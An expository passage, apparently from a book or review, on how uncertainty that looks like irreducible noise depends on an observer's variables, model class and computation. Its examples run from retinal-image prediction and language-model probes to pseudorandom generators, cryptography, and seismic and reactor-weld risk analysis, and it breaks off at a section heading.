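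A model can also overestimate noise when its class contains the right rule but training fails to reach it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) demonstrate this in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* with a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting points. Disagreement between the networks serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In part of the input range, the true curve oscillates rapidly and has almost no noise. The networks missed the oscillations because of regularisation, which discourages complicated rules during training. Each network learns its noise level from its own errors, so missing the oscillations inflated the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic estimate stayed low because the networks largely agreed.

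The ensemble counted reducible error as aleatoric, which is worse than getting the total wrong because it would discourage people from trying to reduce that error. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds on how much uncertainty is reducible.

### Structure in medical images

Neural networks have found patterns in medical images where specialists saw none. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. They scored predictions of sex by AUC, here the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The networks scored 0.97 on two separate groups of patients,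 of 12,026 and 999 people. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) cites psychophysical evidence that ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from these photographs better than chance.

Predictions of some other traits from the same photographs were much weaker. Poplin and colleagues report an R² of 0.74 for age, 0.36 for systolic blood pressure and 0.13 for body-mass index in the larger group. They report 0.09 for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar available only in the smaller group. The low score for HbA1c doesn't prove that the images lack the information, as the high score for sex proves they contain it, because a different network or more data might still improve the prediction.

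Simpler models have found part of the same structure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) cites an AUC of 0.78 for logistic regression on features such as blood vessel angles and optic disc shape, compared with 0.93 and 0.97 for deep networks. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people. It also mixes the limits of the simple model with the limits of its inputs, since a short list of measurements leaves out most of the image.

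Later work confirms that sex can be predicted from retinal photographs, but performance varies. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Images using CNNs* (2024) reports AUCs from 0.93 to 0.95. In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021), Munk, Kurmann and colleagues obtained an AUC of only 0.80 in a mixed clinical population, and 0.90 when they used three-dimensional retinal scans. A review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (2024), describes a model by Korot and colleagues that predicted sex correctly for 86.5% of images like those it had trained on and 78.6% of images from elsewhere.

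Accuracy figures like these give an upper bound on the noise. If a predictor of a two-way outcome is wrong in some share of cases, the noise given its inputs can't exceed the entropy of a coin that lands tails that often. An accuracy of 86.5% therefore means that at most 0.57 bits of noise remained, and 78.6% means at most 0.75 bits, though a better model could lower either bound. For someone who can only guess, the noise is about 1 bit.

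In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms, including tests on data from other hospitals. Radiologists widely believed that it was almost impossible to identify race from such images.

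Gichoya and colleagues looked for a simple explanation of how networks predict race from medical images and did not find one. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. In most cases, networks predicted race almost as well from one-ninth of the image as from the whole. They also kept much of their accuracy on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognisable.

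Other evidence is less favourable. Gichoya and colleagues cite a study by Jabbour and colleagues that reached an AUC of only 0.66 on 1,296 chest X-rays, and suggest that differences in training may explain the lower score. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were weaker and did not carry over well. According to the paper, the networks were predicting race indirectly, from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large samples of patients.

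A shortcut still reduces the noise in the population where it works, because anything in an image that helps predict the outcome counts as structure. But it may fail at another hospital, so a low noise figure applies to a specific population as well as to specific inputs.

These cases also don't show exactly what the specialists lacked. Radiologists don't normally practise guessing patients' race from thousands of X-rays and checking their answers, so some of their difficulty may come from a lack of training data, which would make it estimation error. Some may also come from an inability to represent the relevant patterns. Either way, the specialists would have been wrong to attribute their uncertainty to the images.

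### What a larger language model finds predictable

For ordinary text, nobody knows the true probability of each next token, so Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model's predictions as a substitute. In their example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, "Sweden", so a model that is uncertain about it lacks knowledge. "Vänern is" could continue in many ways, so even a perfect model would be uncertain.

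Ahdritz and colleagues took tokens that a small model was uncertain about and ran the same text through a larger model of the same family. They labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was nearly certain, and "aleatoric-like" if the larger model was about as uncertain as the small one. The tokens that only the larger model could predict tended to be names, dates and technical terms.

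They then tested whether the small model's internal activations already contained this distinction. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations, to predict the label without access to the larger model. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA as the small model and the 65-billion-parameter version as the larger one, the probe had an AUC of 0.93 on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training. A rule that used only the small model's uncertainty had an AUC of 0.54. The probe, trained only on Wikipedia, still scored 0.79 on computer code.

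These scores come from an easier version of the task that omits intermediate cases. When Ahdritz and colleagues included those cases, accuracy for this pair of models fell from about 85% to about 75%. They also point out that the larger model has gaps in its knowledge, so a better model could predict some of the "aleatoric-like" tokens. The label therefore means noise relative to a 65-billion-parameter model from 2023. An agent that used such a probe to decide which uncertainty to investigate would tend to dismiss as noise what that model couldn't predict, even where a better model could.

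Scaling laws offer an estimate that doesn't depend on one particular model. These formulas describe how a language model's loss falls as its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D, increase. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the following formula, with the loss in nats per token:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The term in N corresponds to approximation error and the term in D to estimation error. The constant, 1.69, is the "irreducible" loss that the formula predicts for an infinitely large model with unlimited data. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.94, and the constant makes up 87% of it.

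Researchers can't measure this constant directly, so they estimate it by extrapolation. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula to data recovered from one of the original charts. Their estimate of the "irreducible" loss was 1.82, which is 0.13 nats higher than the original, although the text and the models were the same.

Even a perfect fit would give a constant that held only for one mix of texts, one tokenizer and one family of models. If no model in the family could use some regularity in the texts, however large the model, the constant would include the loss from missing it. The constant is therefore better read as noise relative to a very large class of models than as the entropy of language.

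### Telling noise from missed structure

If one model predicts new cases better than another from the same inputs, some of the weaker model's apparent noise was structure. In the example of the curve, a step function with only four steps has less error on new cases than any straight line, so the line's error of 0.099 was not all chance. We can conclude this without knowing the true curve. The comparison must use new cases because a wide network can also have low error on data it has memorised.

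Failing to find a better predictor proves much less than finding one, because every attempt may have missed the same patterns. This may have happened to the 160 teams that tried to predict how children's lives would turn out.

Errors that follow a pattern are another sign of missed structure. True noise would average zero everywhere, but here outcomes are about 0.33 below the best straight line around x = 0 and about 0.67 above it at either end of the range. Only an agent that can represent this pattern can detect it. If the linear learner checked its errors by fitting another straight line to them, that line would be flat too, and the learner would find nothing wrong.

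Repeated measurement avoids this problem. If an experimenter sets x to the same value twice, the curve contributes equally to both outcomes, whatever its shape, so they differ only because of noise. Half the average squared difference within such pairs equals the noise variance, here 0.01. Fifty pairs would typically give an estimate within about 20% of that value, which is accurate enough to rule out 0.099.

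The method also works for yes-or-no outcomes. If two cases with identical inputs have different outcomes 18% of the time, every predictor that uses those inputs must be wrong at least 9% of the time. A more capable agent with the same inputs can remove the approximation error, but it can't reduce its error rate below 9%.

The limit doesn't apply to an agent with new inputs. In the exclusive-or example, repeating the trial with A held fixed would show a full bit of noise for every model that uses only A, but there would be no noise for a model that also observed B.

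Exact repetition is often impossible, because no two families have identical survey records and no two photographs have identical pixels. Comparing similar cases instead can mislead, because the differences between them may matter. For example, if the outcome depends only on whether ten bits contain an odd number of 1s, two cases that differ in a single bit always have opposite outcomes, even though there is no noise. The repetitions also need to be independent. Two blood samples taken a minute apart share many temporary, unrecorded conditions, so they will agree more closely than two samples from different days.

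A short phrase such as "Vänern is" occurs many times in text, so we can measure the noise given those two words directly from its different continuations. A passage several pages long probably occurs only once, so we can't measure the noise given that passage in the same way.

Ahdritz and colleagues built an artificial version of this test. They trained a small language model on made-up questions with a one-bit answer. They drew the answer at random, once for some questions and again each time for others, and a marker in each question identified its type. In the examples they show, the model at first gave both possible answers about the same probability for both types. When they then showed it the question with an answer and asked again, the model adopted the answer if it was fixed and ignored it if it was redrawn each time.

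A similar procedure, applied to real text with the model's own guesses as hints, separated epistemic from aleatoric-like uncertainty with an AUC of about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but it failed on the Pythia models.

The fixed questions also show a limit of richer model classes. Their answers never change, so the noise given the question is zero, and repeating a question would reveal this. But the answers follow no rule, so a learner that has not yet seen a particular question has a full bit of uncertainty about its answer. The learner can remove that uncertainty only by seeing the answer, not by being able to represent more rules.

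## Noise relative to how much the agent can compute

Computers usually make "random" numbers by arithmetic. One of the simplest methods, the linear congruential generator, multiplies the latest number by a constant a, adds a constant c, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third constant m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, a sequence that starts at 1 continues with 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6 and then repeats. Anyone who knows the constants can predict every number, but someone who sees only the numbers must first work out the rule.

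With a better generator, working out the rule can take more computation than any observer has. The later numbers are then noise to the observer, even though the numbers it has already seen determine them. The observer has enough data and could easily represent the rule, but it doesn't have enough time to find it.

### Three notions of randomness

Entropy, as Claude Shannon defined it in 1948, is a property of a distribution. In twenty tosses of a fair coin, twenty heads in a row has the same probability as any particular jumble of heads and tails, about one in a million, so both carry 20 bits of surprise. Shannon's theory gives no basis for calling one more random than the other.

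In 1966 the mathematician Per Martin-Löf defined randomness for a single infinite sequence. A random sequence should pass statistical tests, such as containing about as many 1s as 0s. But no sequence can pass every conceivable test, because for any sequence there is a test that only that sequence fails. Martin-Löf therefore counted only tests that a computer program could carry out.

His definition is equivalent to one about compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A sequence is random if there is a constant c such that, for every n, its first n bits have complexity at least n − c. The binary digits of π are not random in this sense, because a short program can generate any number of them. Sequences of coin tosses almost always are. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be compressed by ten bits or more.

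Martin-Löf's tests have no limit on running time, but cryptographers consider only polynomial-time tests, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string, and no polynomial-time test can distinguish its outputs from fair coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 that passing all such tests is equivalent to being unpredictable, meaning that no polynomial-time algorithm can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance.

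| Notion | What it describes | When it counts as random | A million bits made from a 128-bit seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | A distribution | The outcome is uncertain | At most 128 bits of entropy |
| Martin-Löf | One sequence | No computable test finds a pattern | Not random, since a short program produces it |
| Cryptographic | The outputs of a generator | No polynomial-time test finds a pattern | Random, if the generator is secure |

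### Splitting data into structure and noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn the cryptographic notion into a measure of noise. They consider programs that model a dataset X. Within a time limit T, such a program must be able to state the probability of any possible dataset and to draw samples. If it gives the actual data a probability P(X), then someone who has the program can encode the data in about log₂ 1/P(X) bits. The best program, P\*, minimises its own length plus the average length of this code:

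|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of the best program, |P\*|, is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with time T can learn. The average code length under that program is the time-bounded entropy, the unpredictability that remains. For a million fair coin tosses, the best program is very short and treats all strings as equally likely, so the data has almost no epiplexity and a million bits of time-bounded entropy. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either.

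Structure counts only if it saves more bits than it takes to describe. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time, and stating this adds 30 bits to a program that otherwise treats the coin as fair. Using the bias saves 0.531 bits per toss. Over 1,000 tosses this saves 531 bits, so the longer program is better and the time-bounded entropy is 469 bits. Over 20 tosses it would save only about 11 bits, so the shorter program is better and all 20 bits count as noise. The longer program becomes better at 57 tosses.

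The main theorem about noise concerns a secure generator that stretches a random k-bit seed to n bits. For polynomial-time observers, the time-bounded entropy H of the output satisfies

n − 2 − nε < H ≤ n + c

where c is a constant and ε is the largest advantage that any polynomial-time test has in telling the outputs from coin tosses. Take a 128-bit seed and an output of a million bits. There are only 2^128 possible seeds, so the Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits. If ε is one in a billion, nε is 0.001, and the time-bounded entropy is at least 999,997.9 bits, nearly 8,000 times as much. The epiplexity is close to a constant, so the observer can't learn any useful structure from the output either. (The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so figures for a single seed length only illustrate it.)

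The proof turns any fast model that encodes the generator's outputs in noticeably fewer than n bits into a test that would break the generator. Because a model's probabilities sum to 1, it can save t bits or more on at most a 2^−t share of all strings. For example, fewer than one coin-toss string in a thousand allows a saving of ten bits. If the generator's outputs allowed such savings more often, checking the code length would distinguish them from coin tosses, but a secure generator passes every fast test. The share of outputs that save t bits is therefore at most 2^−t + ε. Adding up these shares for every t, and allowing for fractions of a bit, limits the average saving to 2 + nε bits.

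A computer that has the seed can produce the million bits almost instantly, but working back from the output to the seed is hard. Slightly more than the first 128 bits are usually enough to identify the seed, so an observer with unlimited computation could try every seed and then predict the rest without error. At a billion billion seeds per second, though, trying them all would take about ten trillion years. More output doesn't help an observer who lacks the computation for this search, so by the textbook test, this observer's uncertainty would be aleatoric.

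Computation can't replace every missing variable. In the exclusive-or example, let Y be one bit of a message, B one bit of a secret key and A the encrypted bit that a spy intercepts. If the sender uses a new random key bit for each message bit, no amount of computation will reveal the message, because every message of that length fits what the spy has seen. If the sender instead stretches a 128-bit key to encrypt a long English text, a spy with enough computation could try every key and keep the one that produces readable English.

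### What more computation changes

Extra time never raises the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, because every program that finishes within a short limit also finishes within a longer one. But either part can rise while the other falls. Suppose the best program within a short limit is 100 bits long and leaves 50 bits of noise, and a longer limit allows a 20-bit program that leaves 60 bits. The sum falls from 150 to 80 bits, while the time-bounded entropy rises from 50 to 60. The observer could still predict slightly better with the older program, but the definition selects the program with the smallest sum.

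For neural networks, Finzi and colleagues expect that more computation will usually increase epiplexity and reduce time-bounded entropy. They derive this from assumptions about training, one of which is that larger models learn more from each example.

They also measured the two parts on cellular automata, where each cell in a row is 0 or 1 and a fixed rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. The starting row determines the answer, so there is no noise given the inputs.

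Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour, so 48 steps shift the whole pattern 48 places. The models learned this quickly, and the data had little epiplexity or time-bounded entropy for them. Rule 30 sets each cell to the exclusive-or of its left neighbour and a bit that is 1 if the cell or its right neighbour is 1. The models made no progress on this rule, so the result was all noise to them. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, and the models improved slowly throughout training, which gave high epiplexity and a moderate amount of noise. The three rules are about equally simple to state, so the simplicity of a process is a poor guide to how noisy it will look to an observer with limited computation.

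Rule 54 was also an exception to the expected trend. Models that predicted the final row directly had to learn how the moving patterns behave, and their epiplexity at first rose with computation. Above a certain compute budget, a model that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this model had probably learned the rule itself, which takes fewer bits to describe than all the patterns it produces.

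Finzi and colleagues also combined missing variables with limited computation. Their models had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden, the loss eventually fell to h bits, which is the noise due to the hidden cells. But the computation needed to reach this loss grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model were checking all 2^h possible values of the hidden cells against the part of the result it had been given. A model with less computation therefore had more noise than the hidden cells could explain.

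The order in which an observer receives data matters too. Someone who sees two prime numbers can easily predict their product, but someone who sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, and there is no publicly known fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. Shannon's entropy for the whole sequence is the same in both orders. When Finzi and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on eight steps of rule 30, it predicted the later row from the earlier one as well as Shannon's theory allows, but fell short of that limit when predicting the earlier row from the later one.

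### Usable information

An earlier measure had already made entropy depend on the observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with the observer's model class V, which they call a predictive family. They define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average surprise that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. The usable information in X is how much seeing X lowers this figure:

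I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible rule, these quantities equal Shannon's. A larger V cannot raise H_V, because all the old rules are still available. This differs from time-bounded entropy, which can rise because program length also counts.

Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages that an opponent has encrypted. The messages contain a lot of Shannon information about the opponent's plans, but almost none that ordinary language-processing rules can use until someone decrypts them. Processing data can add usable information, even though it can't add Shannon information about anything else. Likewise, the linear learner fitting a curve could get usable information about y from x² but not from x.

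As with Shannon's entropy, extra inputs are guaranteed to help only on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which also uses the measure, notes that usable information can be negative for a single case, meaning that the model would have done better without the input.

Finzi and colleagues object that this measure limits the time needed to use a rule but not the time needed to find it. In their own experiments, training and prediction share one budget, but their formal definition doesn't fully solve the problem because it limits only how long the finished program runs. If a generator's seed is fixed, the best program could contain the seed, and the time-bounded entropy would be zero even if nobody could find that program. The theorem avoids this by averaging over random seeds.

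### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on sequences from linear congruential generators, then tested them on sequences whose multiplier a and increment c had not appeared in training. The network had to infer the pattern from its context, the numbers it had seen so far in that sequence. With a fixed modulus, the transformers could do this for moduli up to 2^32, about 4.3 billion. The context needed for perfect accuracy grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus, so a modulus 16 times as large required about twice as many numbers.

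The networks exploited a weakness in these generators. When the modulus is a power of two and the sequence takes every possible value before repeating, the lowest binary digit repeats every 2 numbers, the lowest two every 4, the lowest three every 8, and so on. In the sequence that begins 1, 8, 11, 10, for example, odd and even numbers alternate. The first number is 1 (binary 0001), so an observer who has seen eight numbers can infer that the ninth will also end in 001, which makes it either 1 or 9 (it is 9). Even without knowing a or c, the observer has reduced the noise from 4 bits to 1. Tao and colleagues found that their networks copied low digits in this way and used other earlier numbers to predict the high ones. Accuracy rose in steps as the context length reached successive powers of two.

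When the modulus also varied, the networks succeeded for unseen moduli up to 2^16. One part of the network tracked the largest number so far, which gave a rough estimate of the modulus. Networks with fewer than three layers did much worse. The successful networks first learned to copy sequences that repeated within the context, and later improved suddenly when they learned to predict the longer ones. An estimate of the noise made before that improvement would have been far too high.

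These patterns are harder to detect in practical generators. A permuted congruential generator updates a hidden number by the linear rule, then scrambles its binary digits and outputs only some of them. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks with up to about 50 million parameters on generators of this kind, with moduli from 2^14 to 2^22. The networks again predicted sequences with unseen constants, but they needed more context. To exceed 90% accuracy, they needed a count of previous numbers equal to about half the square root of the modulus, or 128 for a modulus of 2^16 and 1,024 for 2^22.

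Larger networks needed less context. At a modulus of 2^16, they were as accurate after 128 numbers as smaller networks were after 256. So between the 128th and 256th numbers, the same sequence was much noisier for a small network than for a large one.

Tao and Barkeshli also tested how much of the hidden number they could conceal, using a simpler generator that truncates the number without scrambling it. With a modulus of 2^16, they output only the highest of its 16 binary digits. The network still predicted the 256th output correctly 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The bound on noise from accuracy implies that at most 0.29 bits of noise remained in that output, although the sequence would look like a series of fair coin tosses.

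The method failed at larger moduli when the networks trained only on the target generator. At a modulus of 2^20, a network trained for 75,000 steps predicted the 640th number correctly only 4% of the time. That was better than the 0.1% or so expected from guessing, but most of the sequence was still effectively noise to it. Starting from a network already trained on a modulus of 2^18 avoided a long period without progress and gave much higher accuracy. Adding a few sequences from a smaller modulus during training improved accuracy further.

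A network of the same design succeeded with different training, so the model class did not cause the failure. Li and Zeng (2025) prove in *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* that a single-layer transformer can exactly generate the numbers of a linear congruential generator. But generating a sequence from known constants is much easier than inferring from its outputs how to continue it.

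### How far the method could reach

NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical computing, uses a permuted generator with a modulus of 2^128 by default. If the square-root pattern continued that far, the context needed would be impossibly long.

| Modulus | Numbers needed for 90% accuracy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 128 | Experiment |
| 2^20 | 512 | Experiment |
| 2^22 | 1,024 | Experiment |
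| 2^64 | 2.1 billion | Extrapolation |
| 2^128 | 9.2 billion billion (2^63) | Extrapolation |

A computer generating a billion numbers per second would need almost 300 years to produce this much context. The extrapolation goes far beyond the tested range, so the true figure could be very different. But even if the required context grew much more slowly, following the fourth-root pattern of the simpler generators, a network would need around four billion numbers, which would still put NumPy's generator out of reach.

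Other methods need far less data. Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack by Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers the internal state of this type of generator from 64 outputs. It takes up to 20,000 processor hours, or less than a day on a thousand processors. The attacker must know the multiplier, the modulus and the scrambling procedure, which NumPy's public source code includes. An agent that could identify the generator and run the attack would face almost no noise, while one that only looked for patterns in the outputs might see noise for centuries. NumPy's generator was never meant for cryptography, and a generator can pass statistical tests without being secure.

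### Unproved assumptions

Nobody has proved that any generator is secure in the cryptographic sense. Secure generators exist only if there are one-way functions, which are quick to compute but which no polynomial-time algorithm can reverse for more than a negligible share of inputs.

A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Checking a candidate seed is quick, because one can run the generator and compare the outputs. If P equalled NP, finding the seed would also be quick, in the sense of taking polynomial time, and no generator would be secure. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) still treated the problem as open in late November 2026. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that one-way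 functions exist, because it might show only that some cases are hard, while cryptography needs typical cases to be hard.

People therefore trust cryptographic noise largely because many attempts to break it have failed. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They did not find weaknesses in the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. When someone breaks a cipher completely, anyone who has the method and kept old messages that looked like noise can read them, although the messages have not changed.

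Smaller differences in computation may also matter. Finzi and colleagues point out that cryptographers have built schemes meant to resist only observers with limited computing time, for example time that grows with the square of the input length. The output of such a scheme could be noise to one observer and predictable to another with only moderately more computation.

For limited memory, there is a proof that does not depend on these assumptions. Suppose Y is 1 if some unknown subset of 1,000 random bits contains an odd number of 1s. A learner with roughly a million bits of memory can store about 1,000 examples, solve for the subset, and then predict Y perfectly. Finzi and colleagues cite a theorem by Ran Raz that if a learner's memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of bits, the number of examples it needs grows exponentially. To a learner with far too little memory, Y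 would look like fair coin tosses for as many examples as it could practically observe.

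## Competing views on what remains of the distinction

The noise that remains for a predictor depends on its variables, model class and computation, so "irreducible" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies which of these may change. Researchers disagree about what this means for the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Engineers have long used the two labels for practical convenience. Some machine learning researchers want to replace them, others defend them, and one proposes adding a third.

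### Labels for what a modeller expects to reduce

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory (the engineers' word for aleatoric) if not. Two modellers with different budgets could therefore correctly label the same uncertainty differently.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen consider the labels useful because they show which uncertainties further work might reduce. They give more weight to the fact that epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on each other. For example, if three identical backup pumps each have a 10% probability of failing in an emergency, epistemic uncertainty can make their failures dependent.

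| Where the 10% comes from | One given pump fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chance faults in each pump | 10% | 0.1% |
| Even odds that the design never fails or fails 20% of the time | 10% | 0.4% |
| A 10% chance that a design flaw stops every pump | 10% | 10% |

The uncertainty about any one pump is the same in each row. But an engineer who mistook a possible design flaw for separate chance faults would underestimate the risk of losing all three pumps by a factor of 100.

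### Earthquakes and reactor welds

Seismic hazard analysis estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given strength. It uses ground-motion models, which predict the median shaking from an earthquake and the spread around that median. Most places have few recordings, so traditional models pool data from a broad region and assume the same median and spread apply throughout it. According to *Overview and Introduction to Development of Non-Ergodic Earthquake Ground-Motion Models* (2021), recordings from a growing number of instruments have revealed systematic differences between locations. Newer models estimate these differences, which lowers the aleatoric spread, and error in the estimates counts as epistemic uncertainty. *A Non-ergodic Effective Amplitude Ground-Motion Model for California* (2021) puts the aleatoric variance of such models 60 to 70% below that of traditional ones.

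This matters most for rare, strong shaking. If the natural logarithm of the shaking has a standard deviation of 0.7, one earthquake in a thousand will produce shaking more than 8.7 times the median. Reducing the variance by 65% lowers that threshold to 3.6 times the median. *A Non-ergodic Spectral Acceleration Ground Motion Model for California* (2021) finds, in an example for a site in Berkeley, that location-specific modelling can change the mean ground-motion level by a factor of two to four at moderate to long return periods. The estimate can rise as well as fall, because a particular site may shake more than the regional median.

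Those improvements depend on local recordings. Without new data, changing the model can shift uncertainty between aleatoric and epistemic and still alter a decision. In *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a panel of the US National Academies compares two models of earthquakes near a site in the eastern United States. One assumes that earthquakes strike at random across an area, while the other assumes that they occur on faults whose number, locations and properties are uncertain. Geologists know little about these faults, so both models give about the same average hazard, but the fault model has far more epistemic uncertainty.

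Suppose, for example, that the random model gives damaging shaking an annual probability of 0.1%. The fault model gives a 10% chance that a dangerous fault is nearby, which would make the annual probability 0.91%, and a 90% chance that there is none, which would make it 0.01%. The average is again 0.1%, but the median is 0.01%. A regulator who requires a probability below 0.02% would reject the site using either model's average, but approve it using the fault model's median. The panel notes that analysts often prefer the median, and objects that such decisions depend on an essentially arbitrary choice of how much uncertainty to treat as epistemic.

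The panel also argues that the label alone shouldn't affect a bet. Uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric before the toss and epistemic once the coin has landed but is still hidden, yet a rational bettor would accept the same odds in both cases. But it can matter whether the estimate might change later. If new research raises the estimated hazard for a finished building, the owner may have to pay for expensive strengthening, while a lower estimate saves little. A designer should therefore allow for any uncertainty that research may resolve during the building's life.

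Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012), in *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, tested the effect of relabelling at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. They modelled a weld in a nuclear reactor's pipework, where slowly growing cracks lower the pressure at which the pipe would burst. Seven versions of their analysis used the same probability distributions for the inputs and differed only in which inputs they labelled epistemic. (An eighth treated the parameters of two distributions as uncertain too.)

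In each version, they drew 3,000 sets of values for the epistemic inputs and, for each set, 3,000 sets of values for the aleatoric ones. When they pooled each version's nine million burst pressures, the distributions were virtually identical across versions. They then tried a more cautious summary that kept the labels separate, averaging the burst pressure over the aleatoric draws for each set of epistemic values and finding the level that 95% of these averages exceeded. This level varied by more than 30 megapascals between versions, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals.

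The variation arises because averaging hides the spread due to any input labelled aleatoric. Labelling an influential input epistemic instead spreads out the averages, which lowers the cautious estimate. The stress left in the weld after manufacture and the strength of the metal had the most influence.

No version of the model contained new information about the weld, so the calculated safety margin depended partly on the labels. Unwin and colleagues conclude that analysts who want to keep the distinction in models like this one need a more consistent way to assign the labels. Their model was a simplified demonstration, and one version labelled all the main inputs epistemic, so disputes over one or two minor inputs would probably affect the margin less. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition would not settle disputes over labels, because competent modellers can disagree about which uncertainties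 they will be able to reduce.

### Replacing the two words

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Bickford Smith and colleagues, argues that the trouble comes from using two words for too many quantities. Researchers use "aleatoric" for the randomness of training data, the randomness of test data, the average entropy in the standard formula, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited data. They use "epistemic" for uncertainty about parameters, the mutual information in the formula, and the fall in entropy that unlimited data would bring. These quantities can differ widely. For example, many settings of a network's weights may produce the same predictions, so a learner can be very unsure of the weights but not of the outcome.

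Their replacement starts from a decision. An agent's uncertainty is the loss it expects from the best action available to it:

h = min over actions a of E[ℓ(a, z)]

Here z is the unknown outcome, ℓ(a, z) is the loss if the agent takes action a and z occurs, and E averages over the agent's current beliefs about z. The value of new data is the fall in h, averaged over the data the agent might receive.

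For a bettor who loses one unit for each wrong call, h is the probability of getting the next call wrong. The table compares a fair coin with a coin whose probability of heads is either 0.1 or 0.9.

| Trial tosses first | Wrong calls, fair coin | Wrong calls, unknown coin | Average entropy, unknown coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 18% | 0.680 |
| 2 | 50% | 18% | 0.589 |
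| 3 | 50% | 12% | 0.529 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 10% | 0.469 |

A second trial toss lowers the entropy but doesn't help this bettor. If it matches the first toss, the bettor makes the same call with more confidence, and if it doesn't, the bettor is back to guessing. A forecaster scored on stated probabilities would benefit from the second toss. The amount of uncertainty that new data can reduce therefore depends on the agent's goal, as well as on how it learns and which data it collects. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is well defined once someone specifies a loss, a learning method and a policy for collecting data.

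The split usually can't be calculated, because it is defined in terms of unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount of new data instead, although this requires simulating the data with a model that may be wrong. In their comparisons, the standard epistemic term was still better than total entropy for choosing which data to label, even though it was a worse estimate of how far entropy would eventually fall. They suggest that it tracks how much the next few observations will reveal about the parameters, which is what matters when choosing the next data point.

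Because h depends on the agent's own beliefs, it also falls when the agent becomes confidently wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore insist on checking predictions against outside evidence. Alamri and colleagues object that the expected fall in h from new data leaves out other resources that could lower it, such as a richer model class.

### Defending the distinction

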